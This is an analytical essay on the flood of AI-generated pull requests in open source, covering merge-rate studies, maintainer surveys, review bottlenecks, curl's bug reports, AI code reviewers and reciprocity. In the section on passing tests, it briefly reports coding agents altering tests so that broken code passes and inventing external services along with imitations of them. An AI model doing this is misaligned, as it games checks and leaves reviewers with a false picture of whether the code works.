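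The share of pull requests merged fell less for all contributors together than for either group separately. A large shift towards the group with the higher merge rate could explain this, but the mix of contributors barely changed. The researchers fitted a separate model to each series, so the estimates need not be consistent with each other. The overall fall of about 1% is therefore too unreliable to show that merging hardly changed.

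### Whether AI caused the change

Afroz and colleagues have no data on which contributors used AI. Their evidence is that a forecast turned out to be wrong in 2025, when coding agents became common, and they acknowledge that other changes that year could have contributed. They still call their result causal evidence of a crisis across all of open source.

The study has no comparison group of similar projects unaffected by AI. Such a group would be hard to find, but without one the study can't separate the effect of AI from that of, say, more people using GitHub. The forecast may also be too low, because the researchers describe a model that learns the usual level of activity, and such a model can fail to account for ordinary growth. Kibana, a tool for displaying data made by the company Elastic, went from 303 pull requests a week in 2023 to 364 in 2024 and 545 in 2025. Some of the 2025 increase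 would probably have happened without AI.

The researchers checked their method with placebo tests, which treated January 2024 as the date of the change. A sound model should find no effect at that date. Theirs found none for pull requests, which counts in the study's favour, but it found significant effects for issues a year before the supposed cause, so something else was already changing how people filed and closed them. The issue results also partly contradicted the theory, since people opened 8.12% fewer issues than expected in 2025, not more. The researchers say they interpret the issue results more cautiously, and I think those results deserve very little weight.

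The cut-off date, 1 January 2025, is also crude. The researchers chose a whole calendar year because developers adopted AI coding tools gradually and any exact date would have been arbitrary. In the Namur data, flagged requests were rare until the autumn. If most of the damage came late in the year, averaging over all twelve months would understate it, but an increase in the spring would be harder to attribute to autonomous agents.

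Timing also affects the merge figures. A request from January 2023 had years to be accepted, while one from December 2025 may have had only a few months. The researchers compiled their list of projects in March 2026 but don't say when they collected the outcomes, so some recent requests that maintainers later merged may count as unmerged. The placebo test can't detect this because every request from 2024 had much longer to be merged. Still, delay is unlikely to explain the whole drop among one-time contributors. About 9% of their 2025 requests would have to have been open when the outcomes were collected and merged later, which seems like a lot.

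The same problem looks more serious for issues. The share that projects had completed fell most steeply in the last weeks of 2025, and the researchers suggest that agents had begun to generate bug reports in large numbers. But projects had also had the least time to deal with issues from those weeks. Recent newcomers also complicate the counts, because someone who first contributed in December and came back in February would count as a one-time contributor.

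If AI did cause the drop in merging, it could have done so without making the code worse. A maintainer who has read ten slop pull requests may be quicker to reject the next one from an unfamiliar name, which would lower the merge rate for honest newcomers too. The data fit this explanation and a decline in quality equally well, and both could be true.

The sample leaves out some of the projects that may have suffered most. The researchers removed archived repositories and any that had switched off pull requests or issues, so a project that had responded to slop by switching off pull requests would have been excluded.

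### What maintainers estimate

In a survey published on 20 October 2026 by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many large open-source projects, maintainers estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests are low-quality "AI slop", a figure that is now widely repeated. The estimate for large projects is 31% (*New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*).

The survey had 234 respondents, including both contributors and maintainers. Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat Funded a Report*, points out that the 25% is based on estimates from 111 of them, not a count. The Linux Foundation recruited people through its own newsletters and social media, and through partners including Red Hat, the software company that sponsored the report. Its invitation, *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, asked for 15 to 20 minutes and offered a discount on training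 courses in return. The survey was open to people who did not use AI and was available in English, Chinese and Japanese. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more willing to spend the time.

Large projects, those with more than 50 contributors, reported more trouble on most measures:

| Maintainers' answers | All projects | Large projects |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions have increased | 59% | 69% |
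| Estimated share of pull requests that are slop | 25% | 31% |

Carter's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* reports that 64% of surveyed maintainers on large projects said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. Their leading concern was burnout (63%), followed by the quality of contributions (60%). On smaller projects, quality was still the leading concern.

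These differences are plausible but imprecise. If about 111 maintainers answered the question about growth, chance could move the 59% by about nine percentage points in either direction, and the figure for large projects comes from an even smaller group. An average of maintainers' estimates also differs from a share of all pull requests. Unless the foundation adjusted for size, a maintainer who sees three requests a month counts as much as one who sees three hundred.

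It also isn't clear that everyone was estimating the same thing. Carter, who runs the foundation's research, describes the 25% as submissions that are both low quality and AI-generated. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes the figure for large projects as changes that are either low quality or AI-generated, which would include good AI-assisted work. The difference matters for a library like de Icaza's, where most requests involve AI and many are useful.

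In the survey, 71% of maintainers also said that AI makes it easier for newcomers to start contributing, although 53% said it had not improved trust in their community and only 13% said it had. Contributors estimated that AI cut the time they spent writing code by about half, but about one in five said it slowed them down on the most complex tasks. Six in ten said they check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, according to Zorz, and about one in five never mention that they used AI.

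Those answers seem to conflict with the flagged requests, where only about one sender in seven disclosed AI use at the start. But the survey and the count could both be accurate for the people they reached. People who read a foundation's newsletter and complete a long questionnaire are likely to be careful contributors, while the Namur sample consists of requests that had already annoyed a maintainer. People also tend to describe their own habits favorably.

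Of the 119 people who answered the survey's question about AI policies, 35% said their project had a formal policy allowing AI, 10% said it banned AI contributions, 23% said it was planning a policy, and 32% said it had no policy and no plans for one. Rudra reports that about a quarter of projects had no way of checking AI-assisted contributions. Without such checks, some maintainers must have been estimating the amount of slop largely from memory.

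### GitHub's totals and the agents that sign their work

GitHub can see far more activity than any outside researcher. In *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026), the company uses its annual Octoverse data to report that growth in open source has brought "pain points". The title of its 2025 Octoverse report gives a growth rate of one new developer every second, which would be more than 31 million in a year. Afroz and colleagues note that the data also show a rise in merged pull requests.

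Given these figures, a rise in pull requests would be unsurprising even without AI. They don't help much in measuring slop, because a count of merged requests excludes the ones that maintainers reject. Platform-wide totals also mix volunteers' projects with companies' own work, where a colleague has usually agreed to the change in advance.

Another way is to count pull requests that list a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, as a co-author. AI World (2026) did this for a million repositories of critical open-source software and found that these requests rose from 2% of the total in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. The share of requests that were rejected fell over roughly the same period, so acceptance did not collapse overall despite the rapid increase in AI-written code.

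This method finds only contributors who leave the agent's name on the pull request, so it misses people who hide their AI use or paste code from a chatbot. The 10% also includes maintainers who use agents on their own projects, as Wathan does at Tailwind, and who naturally approve most of the results. AI-assisted work by insiders could be growing quickly and going well while pull requests from strangers get worse.

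RedMonk, a firm of industry analysts, found far less AI in the code that projects had accepted. Of about 24,000 commits to 15 critical infrastructure projects in the first half of 2026, only dozens had a machine as their recorded author, well under 1%. The firm describes this as a lack of proof and warns that its method misses some changes, including requests that a project combines into a single commit when merging. These 15 established projects may also be unusually cautious. The count also covers only commits that maintainers accepted, so a project could reject a hundred bad requests a week without changing the result.

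### A small average and a flood

Maintainers who describe a flood of pull requests and researchers who measure a 6.8% rise can both be right. If 100 projects each normally get 20 pull requests a week, they get 2,000 in all. If five of them start getting 50 a week while the other 95 see no change, the total rises by 150, or 7.5%, even though those five are getting two and a half times as many as before.

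A single project can have a large effect on an average. Kibana's pull requests rose by 181 a week between 2024 and 2025, equal to about a third of the 520 extra requests that Afroz and colleagues estimate for all 294 projects, although the two figures use different baselines. Kibana belongs to a company, so much of its growth may come from paid staff and be unrelated to slop. Slop was even more concentrated in the Namur study, where the typical affected project had four or five flagged requests in two years and the transformers project had 454.

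Popular projects attract this attention because they look better on a CV and publish more beginner tasks, and because agents told to find well-known projects will find the same ones. Large projects also have more maintainers, but nothing in the survey suggests that they have enough to absorb the extra work. The maintainers of the busiest projects are also the best known, so the people writing about the problem tend to be those most affected by it.

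Weekly averages can also hide bursts of requests. DataFusion received 12 from one account in under three hours. Averaged over a year, those would add less than a quarter of a request a week, but someone still had to deal with all 12. Counts also don't measure how much work each request causes, which may have grown now that bad requests are harder to spot.

The two main studies also cover different periods. The comparison with the forecast ends in December 2025, when maintainers were flagging a few dozen requests a month at most. That monthly number rose more than fivefold between January and May 2026, so the 6.8% rise is an estimate for the year before this increase. Vanderose and the other Namur researchers decline to predict whether the level from May to July will hold. A steady 330 or so a month could mean that the supply of slop has stopped growing, or that tired maintainers have stopped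 bothering to label it.

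## Why reviewing is the scarce resource

The complaint about LLM-generated pull requests is that they take up too much of reviewers' time. Coding agents have made changes easy to produce, but people still need time to judge them. Those people are often unpaid, and a contributor who sends a bad request doesn't have to spend that time. If all of this is true, a project can be worse off for receiving more pull requests, even when some of them are good.

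Records from large companies show programmers writing code faster than it gets reviewed. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers at Meta submitted 51% more changes a month than a year earlier, and that the average change was about twice as long. It attributes more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer wanted them to double their merged pull requests by using AI. They reached that target in the tenth month, by which time each reviewer was handling about twice as many requests as before.

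Those companies pay their reviewers and can tell programmers to review code instead of writing it, but nobody can order volunteers to do that. The developer spf13 created Cobra, a library that hundreds of thousands of programs use to interpret typed commands, and Afero, which handles files. spf13 counts 118 open pull requests on Cobra and 55 on Afero, and hasn't meaningfully reviewed any of them in months. A report of a security hole in Afero had been open since June 2025, but spf13 discovered it only while writing about the backlog.

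A company also pays for both the writing and the reviewing, so it has a reason to care if one employee saves ten minutes by taking an hour of another's time. An outside contributor who prompts an agent and moves on has no such reason. Economists would call the reviewer's lost time an externality, a burden that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. Careful contributors do part of the work themselves by reading the code, testing it and answering questions, but nothing forces them to, and careless pull requests enter the same queue.

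Developers were describing this imbalance by September 2025, when Baltes and colleagues collected their 1,154 posts by searching Hacker News and three Reddit forums for "ai slop". One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers, and one reviewer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". The researchers sorted the posts into 15 themes, using Claude Code to assign the labels, and one of them then checked every label and changed 234. The most common theme, in 256 posts, was the incentives and other pressures that produce slop. The limits of AI tools came up in 227 and countermeasures in 226.

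The search found only people who already used the insult, and the researchers dropped one thread because it was about using AI successfully, so they make no claim about how common these views are. Several of the complaints are about colleagues, which shows that the imbalance is not limited to volunteers.

### What passing tests leave undecided

Reviewing takes effort because automatic tests can't settle whether to merge a pull request. A test only shows that the program gives the expected result in a case somebody thought of. The reviewer also has to work out what problem the change is meant to solve and whether anyone has that problem. They have to decide whether the change fits the rest of the design, including plans that exist only in the maintainers' heads, and whether the project wants to maintain the extra code for years. spf13 considers this far harder than writing new code, because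 much of the necessary knowledge isn't in the code, the comments or the issues.

Tests are also weaker evidence when a model wrote them along with the code, since both can contain the same mistaken assumption. In posts that Baltes and colleagues collected, developers described agents changing a test so that broken code would pass. One agent made up external services, then wrote imitations of them for the program to use. A reviewer can catch some of this by running a new test on the old code, where it should fail because the bug is still there. In their paper on the software commons, Baltes and colleagues want hosting sites to run this check automatically. It can confirm that a test detects a fault, but not that the fault matters to anyone.

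Reviewers say they trust passing tests less when they think AI wrote the change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience, recruited through GitHub projects and LinkedIn. Respondents said how likely they were to accept various changes without further explanation if all the automatic checks passed. For a refactor, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52.3% were likely or very likely to accept the change if a human wrote it, and 19.7% if AI generated it. For simple tidying, the figures were 86.2% for human-written changes and 73.6% for AI-generated ones.

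These gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship. The question about human work always came first, and the one about AI work mentioned human explanation, which may have prompted people to want it. Still, it makes sense that refactors show the largest gap, because a refactor is supposed to leave the code's behavior unchanged, and no set of tests can establish that for every case.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same survey to examine what reviewers need before they approve a change. For AI-written changes, 55.2% of respondents considered thinking through the critical cases themselves sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% a human-written one. Respondents described their own habits, so the figures don't measure how much extra time this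 takes. But reasoning through edge cases is slow, and respondents do more of it when they can't assume that the author already has.

### An illustrative calculation

In an invented example, a maintainer has 10 hours a week for reviewing and each pull request takes 30 minutes, so the maintainer can review 20 a week. If 30 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 10 a week, or 520 in a year.

Now suppose that one request in ten is useful. The maintainer has to spend five hours reviewing ten requests to get one change worth merging. If the maintainer could have written that change in two hours, reviewing has wasted three. In general, when a review takes *r* hours and a share *p* of requests is useful, each useful change takes *r*/*p* hours of review. If the maintainer would need *w* hours to write the change, reviewing saves time only when *p* is greater than *r*/*w*. Here *r*/*w* is 0.5/2, so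 more than a quarter of requests would have to be useful.

The answer changes a great deal if the maintainer can spot a useless request quickly:

| Share of requests that are useful | Review time per useful change if every request takes 30 minutes | Review time per useful change if useless ones take 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 hour | 35 minutes |
| 1 in 4 | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| 1 in 10 | 5 hours | 1 hour 15 minutes |
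| 1 in 20 | 10 hours | 2 hours 5 minutes |

If rejecting a bad request takes five minutes, the maintainer saves time overall as long as slightly more than 5% of requests are useful. If one in ten is useful, handling all 30 of the week's requests would take less than four hours. Maintainers could easily reject the T-shirt spam of 2020 that quickly, but a plausible patch from an agent may need the full half hour, so the same number of bad requests can take several times as long.

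Coding agents also save maintainers time on their own changes. If an agent lets the maintainer write and check the change in 30 minutes, reviewing other people's pull requests saves no time, even when every one is useful. Steve Ruiz, the founder of tldraw, has questioned the value of outside code for much the same reason. This calculation leaves out some benefits to the project, though, since a contributor may have found a problem the maintainer didn't know about or may later become a maintainer.

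### When effort limited the queue

Until recently, the effort of writing a patch limited how many pull requests maintainers had to review. A person could write only so many, and few people would spend a weekend on a change they didn't need. This filter was crude, because it shut out users who had found a real fault but couldn't program, and let through determined people with bad ideas.

An agent does most of the work of writing a patch, so maintainers can learn little from the patch about the person who sent it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% of respondents selected a vague or generic description as a reason for putting off an AI-written pull request, more than chose any other reason. A polished description is no longer much reason to trust a contributor either, because a model can write one for someone who has never read the code.

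Respondents preferred to judge newcomers by how they behaved during the review. A professional reply to the first round of feedback was highly or extremely influential for 82.4%, and evidence of testing for 81.2%. Only 23.4% gave the same weight to an active GitHub profile. Rahman and colleagues argue that it is hard to respond well to feedback without understanding the change. That may be less true now that a contributor can paste the feedback into a chatbot. Judging newcomers by their replies also helps only after the maintainer has written some feedback, when most of the reviewing time has already gone.

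### DataFusion in autumn 2026

Andrew Lamb's description of Apache DataFusion shows the project losing this filter within a few months. It had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first request there each month more than tripled between June and October. Besides the account that sent 12 requests in under three hours, Lamb found several that had sent requests to more than 20 projects in 30 days.

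The number of open pull requests can rise because more arrive or because reviewers close them more slowly. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, admits that part of the delay comes from his own habit of starting too many things at once. But slower reviewing wouldn't explain why so many more new accounts were sending requests.

The old practice was to put newcomers first, because DataFusion needed programmers and teaching people was an investment in the community. By October the project had more code than it could review, and helping newcomers took Lamb's time away from people who had contributed for years, who often waited weeks for a reply. Two large projects, one on how DataFusion combines tables and one on how it skips data it doesn't need, were moving more slowly than he wanted. His comments on new pull requests often got replies within minutes that looked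 like unedited AI output, and he learned little from them.

Lamb decided to match the effort he put into a review to the effort the author had put into the pull request. He can't observe that effort, so his October plan relies on other signs. He gives priority to requests from people who use the software, from previous contributors, and from GitHub accounts over a year old with a reasonable record elsewhere. He also prioritizes requests that another contributor has already approved.

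The project changed its procedures too:

- Contributors who don't have permission to merge code can have only three requests open at a time, not counting drafts. This makes them choose which ones matter most.
- The AI policy asks agents to open requests only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers are quicker to close those that lack it.
- A script identifies people who send requests in bulk. Maintainers close these requests much sooner if the author ignores their comments.
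- Automatic tests now run on the contributor's own GitHub allowance. On some days in the autumn, jobs on the project's shared machines had waited more than seven hours to start.

Moving the tests cut that wait to minutes because each request now used its sender's computing resources, but no similar fix exists for the human attention that reviewing takes. The number of open requests was still climbing when Lamb wrote about the changes on 1 December, and he doesn't expect that to stop. The limit also can't do much about people who send only one request each, as most of click's flagged senders did.

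Lamb has also become stricter about pull requests that are nearly finished. One change to the program's behaviour began as more than 1,200 lines of code and tests that were hard to check. After several rounds of review, the project merged a 191-line version that made the new behaviour clear. The result was much better but took more reviewing, so a project that insists on clear code can merge fewer changes in the same time.

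Lamb's plan puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because they can't build a record if nobody reviews their first pull request. He calls this a chicken-and-egg problem and trusts motivated people to find a way. Some will, but maintainers won't hear from those who give up.

### Reviewing time as a common pasture

Baltes and colleagues call this a tragedy of the commons, a term from the ecologist Garrett Hardin. In Hardin's example, herders who share a pasture each keep all the profit from an extra cow but split the damage from overgrazing, so they keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. In software, the shared resource is the time and expertise available for review. A contributor gets all the credit for an extra pull request and leaves most of the checking to others.

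The comparison with Hardin's pasture explains how people who mean no harm can together wear out a project. It fits less well on who suffers, because Hardin's herders depend on the pasture and eventually lose it, whereas someone who opens pull requests on 20 projects to improve a CV may not use any of them. A maintainer can also refuse a pull request, while Hardin's pasture is open to all. But deciding which pull requests to refuse takes some of the time that refusing them is meant to save.

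The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had kept shared resources going for a long time, and found that they did it by making and enforcing their own rules. Baltes and colleagues turn her eight design principles into proposals for software projects:

| Ostrom's principle | Proposal for a project |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | State what evidence every request must include before anyone reviews it |
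| Rules that fit local conditions | Ask for more evidence when a change is risky or reviewers are short of time |
| Collective choice | Let contributors and reviewers write and revise the rules together |
| Monitoring | Show the evidence beside the code, and check that new tests can detect errors |
| Graduated sanctions | Return incomplete requests first, and limit repeat offenders later |
| Conflict resolution | Name a maintainer who can settle disputes over a rejection |
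| Recognised right to organise | Have hosting sites and companies support the project's rules |
| Nested governance | Have foundations gather data from many projects and take it to toolmakers and employers |

DataFusion had already adopted some of these proposals. Its community discussed and agreed on its limit, which applies regardless of how the contributor wrote the code. The proposals as a set are untested, and Baltes and colleagues ask projects to measure review effort and defects before and after adopting them.

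The sanctions and the shared rule-making seem the hardest to transfer. They work on people who expect to come back, and a threat to limit future requests means little to someone who has only one to send. The evidence requirement is more promising because it applies to the first request. It also moves some work back to the contributor, as long as the maintainer can check the evidence faster than the code.

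### When the reports became accurate

One reply is that the problem will disappear as models improve. The curl project has already tested a version of that prediction, though with security reports rather than pull requests.

curl used to pay people who reported real vulnerabilities, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. In earlier years somewhat more than 15% of the reports had proved to be vulnerabilities, but Stenberg saw an explosion of AI slop in 2025, and even the reports that weren't obviously slop got worse. One week in January 2026 began with seven reports in sixteen hours. Some described genuine bugs, but after a good deal of checking the team concluded that none was a vulnerability, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026). curl ended the bounty at the end of that month to remove the incentive for badly researched reports.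 Node.js, Django and Fastify, three widely used tools for building web services, were also restricting or dropping platforms for vulnerability reports, as Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse #161*, noted at the time.

Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* that the invented findings largely stopped in spring 2026 and accurate reports took their place. curl received hundreds of these within a few months, all involving AI to some extent. The share of reports that proved to be vulnerabilities had returned to about 15 or 16% by April, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

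The end of the bounty may have driven away some of the worst reporters, but it can't be the main reason the reports improved. Without the money, the number of reports should have fallen, but it doubled. *AI and software security* (2026) describes the same change from useless to useful reports at Mozilla and among Linux kernel developers, which suggests that better models were responsible.

The improvement made things harder for the people reading the reports. Reports were soon arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, more than one a day on average. Stenberg, who is paid to work on curl full time, was spending almost all his days on them, and his wife expressed concern about his hours for the first time. He could dismiss an invented report once he recognized it as false, but for a real one he had to assess the fault, patch it, investigate when it had appeared,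 and publish a notice.

Accurate reports can also be unimportant. In November 2026 an Anthropic service that scans open-source code sent curl 45 vulnerability reports at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the weakness it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports described real faults, but most of these were in combinations of settings that no user had ever complained about. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote.

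curl had changed its rules again by then. From 26 October it has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that more volunteers can help to assess them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a weakness, and presents the change as a matter of the project's survival.

These were bug reports, so the lesson only partly applies to pull requests. A maintainer can't responsibly ignore a real vulnerability, but can turn down a working feature without harming anyone. A good pull request also includes a fix, which saves some of the work that a report creates. Still, the curl case shows that better output doesn't necessarily mean less work for maintainers. If models made every pull request correct, maintainers could reject fewer at a glance and would still have to decide which ones they wanted.

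### What AI reviewers can take over

The more serious objection is that AI can do the reviewing as well. Review would stop being scarce if a model could read each request for a few cents and be right often enough. Vercel, a web-hosting company, already has agents for handling contributions, and a good deal of agent-written code gets no visible human review at all. In a sample of popular projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agents' pull requests had either no recorded review or reviews only from other agents. (Some maintainers may have read them without commenting.)

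Meta has the best evidence that AI can reduce the work of reviewing. When Adams and colleagues described its system, RADAR, it had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them into the company's code. RADAR first checks whether a change comes from an eligible source. A statistical model then estimates the risk that the change will cause a failure, an LLM reads the code, and automatic checks run before the change goes in. The LLM can approve a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds no sign of risk. Any change that fails goes to a human.

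RADAR's median review took 35% less time than a human one. (The paper also reports that the time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible.) Developers later reversed RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR's changes caused serious failures at one fiftieth of the rate. Both rates are low mostly because RADAR picks easy changes and leaves the dangerous ones to people. The system is meant to work this way, and nobody has to read the changes it handles correctly.

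RADAR depends on knowing who sent the change. A set of instructions for Meta's coding agent qualifies only after 60 days without causing a serious failure, and human authors must meet requirements for role and experience. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes are eligible, and none that touch open-source code are. An open-source project can copy the method for its own routine updates, but it has no such record for a stranger's first pull request, which is the kind maintainers complain about.

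Other companies have also reported savings. In *DeputyDev* (2025), an AI assistant shortened reviews in a controlled experiment with more than 200 engineers at the Indian health company Tata 1mg. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) gives the reduction as 23% per pull request and 40% per line of code. Atlassian's *Developer productivity improved with Rovo Dev*, a page promoting the company's own AI reviewer, claims a 30.8% cut in the time a request takes from start to finish. An older tool based on GPT-4 had the opposite effect. According to *How do AI code reviews impact engineering teams?*, developers acted on 73.8% of its comments, but the average request took 8 hours 20 minutes to close instead of 5 hours 52 minutes. The extra comments may have improved the code, but they took time to address.

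The study by He and colleagues is somewhat reassuring about quality. As the load on each reviewer doubled, automated reviews came to cover more requests than human ones, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Developers reversed changes no more often than before, so the missing human attention may not have been adding much. But the reversal rate only captures mistakes that somebody notices and undoes. It doesn't measure whether the code is becoming harder to maintain or whether anyone still understands it.

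Evidence from open source is less favourable. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the changes that AI reviewers suggested, a significantly lower share than for human reviewers, and the adopted AI suggestions added more length and complexity to the code. Stenberg has a higher opinion of the tools. He says that on a complicated change they often find another problem or two, usually a real one, after the human reviewers have run out of objections, but that human reviews are much better overall and keep a change on course. Used this way, AI improves the code but doesn't reduce the amount maintainers have to read.

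Faster reviews can still clear a backlog. In the illustrative calculation, cutting each review by 35%, from 30 minutes to 19.5, would let the maintainer handle almost 31 requests a week instead of 20, just enough to keep up with the 30 that arrive. If 40 arrived, the backlog would grow again, by about nine a week. This assumes that the maintainer's own time falls by the same proportion as the length of the review, which the company figures don't establish. Baltes and colleagues make the general point that as long as a human has to check any part of each contribution, total reviewing time grows with the number of contributions.

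To save more time, the maintainer has to skip some requests, and software can help choose which. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) presents a model that estimates how much work an agent's request will cause before anyone reads it, using simple facts like its size and the types of file it changes. The fifth of requests that the model flagged included 69% of the most laborious ones. But the model doesn't estimate how useful a request is, and a laborious one can be worth the work. In the example, software that rejected all 27 useless requests would leave the maintainer with an hour and a half of reviewing. If it also rejected one of the three useful ones, the project would lose a good change every week and might never find out. Baltes and colleagues would let a tool act alone only after the project has measured the tool's errors and found them acceptable.

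These studies don't rule out that a model could judge whether a change belongs in a project. They tested particular tools, some of them already old, and a project could help by writing down more of what its maintainers know. But someone also has to be responsible for what gets merged. Lamb reports that maintainers increasingly approve pull requests because a coding agent approved them, which he says has made the code worse. He knows of no valuable production system that agents have built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review. curl merges only what its human maintainers have judged to be right, and Stenberg says they won't hand that responsibility to machines. Maintainers who take this view will still have to read the changes, however good the models become.

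The case for AI review is strongest where the alternative is no review. spf13 points out that advice to keep the usual standards assumes someone is available to apply them, and suggests that an AI's answer within a day might be more respectful than permanent silence. That is hard to dispute for a contributor who has waited eight months. Letting the same tool merge the change is dangerous, because a mistake in Cobra could break software that many people rely on.

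## Reciprocity: what users, contributors and AI companies give back

Very few of the people whose programs rely on Cobra can have given spf13 anything for it. That breaks no agreement, because reciprocity in open source is understood more loosely than a direct trade, in which each side knows what the other owes. Someone who benefits from free software gives something to somebody, perhaps years later and on a different project. For example, a programmer who relies on Cobra does their part by answering beginners' questions about an unrelated library.

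The anonymous essay *Will AI cannibalize open-source?* blames AI for ending this arrangement, but it treats two charges as one. The first is that AI companies train on open-source code and return little to the people who wrote it, which the essay calls "extraction without replenishment". The second is that contributors submit LLM-generated pull requests that look like gifts but take up maintainers' time. Either charge could be true without the other.

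### Gifts and cooking pots

*Homesteading the Noosphere* (Raymond, 1998) is the best-known account of why programmers give code away. Raymond thought they lived in a gift culture, where people gain status by giving things away rather than by having things to trade, as in an exchange economy. In his account, gift cultures arise where nobody is short of necessities, and programmers had plenty of disk space, network bandwidth and computing power. That left only the good opinion of other programmers to compete for. A reputation could also lead to a job or a book deal, but he considered this too rare to explain most people's behaviour.

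In some gift systems, anyone who accepts a gift must give one later, but downloading an open-source library creates no such obligation. The blog post *Gift vs. Reputation in OSS* accepts that Raymond used "gift culture" correctly, but argues that the term is almost useless because people apply it to everything from almsgiving to the Kula ring, a ceremonial exchange in the Pacific. For open source, the term means only that users repay authors with recognition, if at all.

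Ghosh (1998), in *Cooking pot markets*, put more weight on what the giver gets to use. People add their work to a common pot and take out what others have added. With a real stew, anyone who eats without contributing leaves less for the rest, but copying software costs almost nothing, so each person can take out the whole contents of the pot. An author loses nothing by giving away a million copies, but Ghosh adds the condition that something must compensate the author for making the original.

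Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, pointed out to Ghosh that he would get everyone else's software for free whether or not he worked on his own. Ghosh replied that everyone knows there would be nothing to take if all the contributions stopped. That explains why the group needs contributors but not why any one person should contribute, which Ghosh attributes to reputation and a wish to put something back. Colin Needham gave that wish as his reason for running the Internet Movie Database, which he had started for fun in 1990. Copying the data remained free, but the database eventually grew so large that he and several others formed a company to work on it full time, and it began to carry advertising.

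Users could also give something back just by using the software. The Times of India ran its internal network on Linux, and Ghosh counts the newspaper as a participant because the problems it ran into helped the developers. Torvalds considered the large number of users a bigger bonus than the extra developers.

By 2020 this picture fitted fewer projects. The description of Eghbal, in *Working in Public*, is of a shift towards solo operators whose code millions of people use. Danco (2020), in *Making is Show Business now*, a review of the book, says it opens by challenging the idea that open source is collaborative. Eghbal sorts projects by whether their users and their developers are growing in number, as *notes on eghbal working in public* (2020) sets out:

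| | Many new users | Few new users |
|---|---|---|
| Many new developers | Federations | Clubs |
| Few new developers | Stadiums | Toys |

In the interview *Nadia Eghbal*, Eghbal says people still tend to think of open source as a kind of kibbutz, where everyone shares the work. Projects that are clubs work roughly like that, and Linux is a federation. In a stadium, a newer type of project, a few developers serve a large crowd, and their attention becomes the scarce resource. Tailwind looks like a stadium, since a handful of people maintain a framework that Wathan says gets more than 110 million installations a week.

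Sending in code, the customary way to give back, suits a club much better than a stadium. If one in a thousand of a club's 2,000 users sends a patch, its maintainers have two patches to review. At the same rate, a stadium with two million users would receive 2,000 patches, and each contributor could sincerely believe they were doing their share.

### What licences require

Open-source licences require little in return from users, and the MIT licence requires almost nothing. The GNU General Public License (GPL) requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer its source code on the same terms. According to Raymond, about half of the packages with explicit licence terms in the largest Linux archive used the GPL in July 1997.

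Even the GPL doesn't require payment. It requires anyone who distributes a modified program to make the source code available to the recipients, who may not include the original author. A company that changes the code only for internal use doesn't have to share it. The AGPL, a stricter version, also covers people who use a modified program over a network. In kevlened's Hacker News thread about Tailwind, the user tazjin advises new projects to choose the AGPL and have contributors sign an agreement, so that the owner can sell the code to companies on other terms. Another user, heavyset_go, also prefers the AGPL, but thinks it works mostly because companies' lawyers dislike it. heavyset_go wants contracts in which anyone who receives the code gives up the right to claim fair use, the exception in American copyright law on which AI companies often rely.

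The essayist accepts that training did not technically break the licences. If that is right, the case against AI companies has to rest on an unwritten custom or on the harm they do.

### Gifts that cost the recipient time

The case against LLM-generated pull requests is easier to make. It assumes that refusing a real gift leaves the recipient no worse off, and that a maintainer has to spend time on a pull request even to refuse it. It also assumes that the sender put in so little effort that submitting the request is no evidence that it's valuable, and that the sender gains something anyway, such as activity on a GitHub profile. When all of this is true, the maintainer is giving something to the sender.

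An LLM-generated pull request doesn't always take more effort from the maintainer than from the contributor. A maintainer can reject some requests in a minute, while a contributor may have tested an AI-assisted fix for days. Someone who has used a library for years and asks an agent to fix a bug in it may be sincerely trying to give back, and the project may even have published a guide inviting such contributions. But maintainers still have to read well-meant code, so a considerate contributor would first ask whether they want the change.

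Neither of the theories from 1998 accounts for the time maintainers spend judging contributions. Raymond noticed that code is harder to value than most gifts, so a programmer's standing depends on the critical judgement of others. He also wrote that most of a maintainer's job would be judging other people's code, but he didn't list time for judging among the things programmers had in abundance. Ghosh's argument depends on free copying, and nobody can copy a maintainer's attention. A patch does fit his model if its author publishes it as a fork, because people who don't want it can ignore it.

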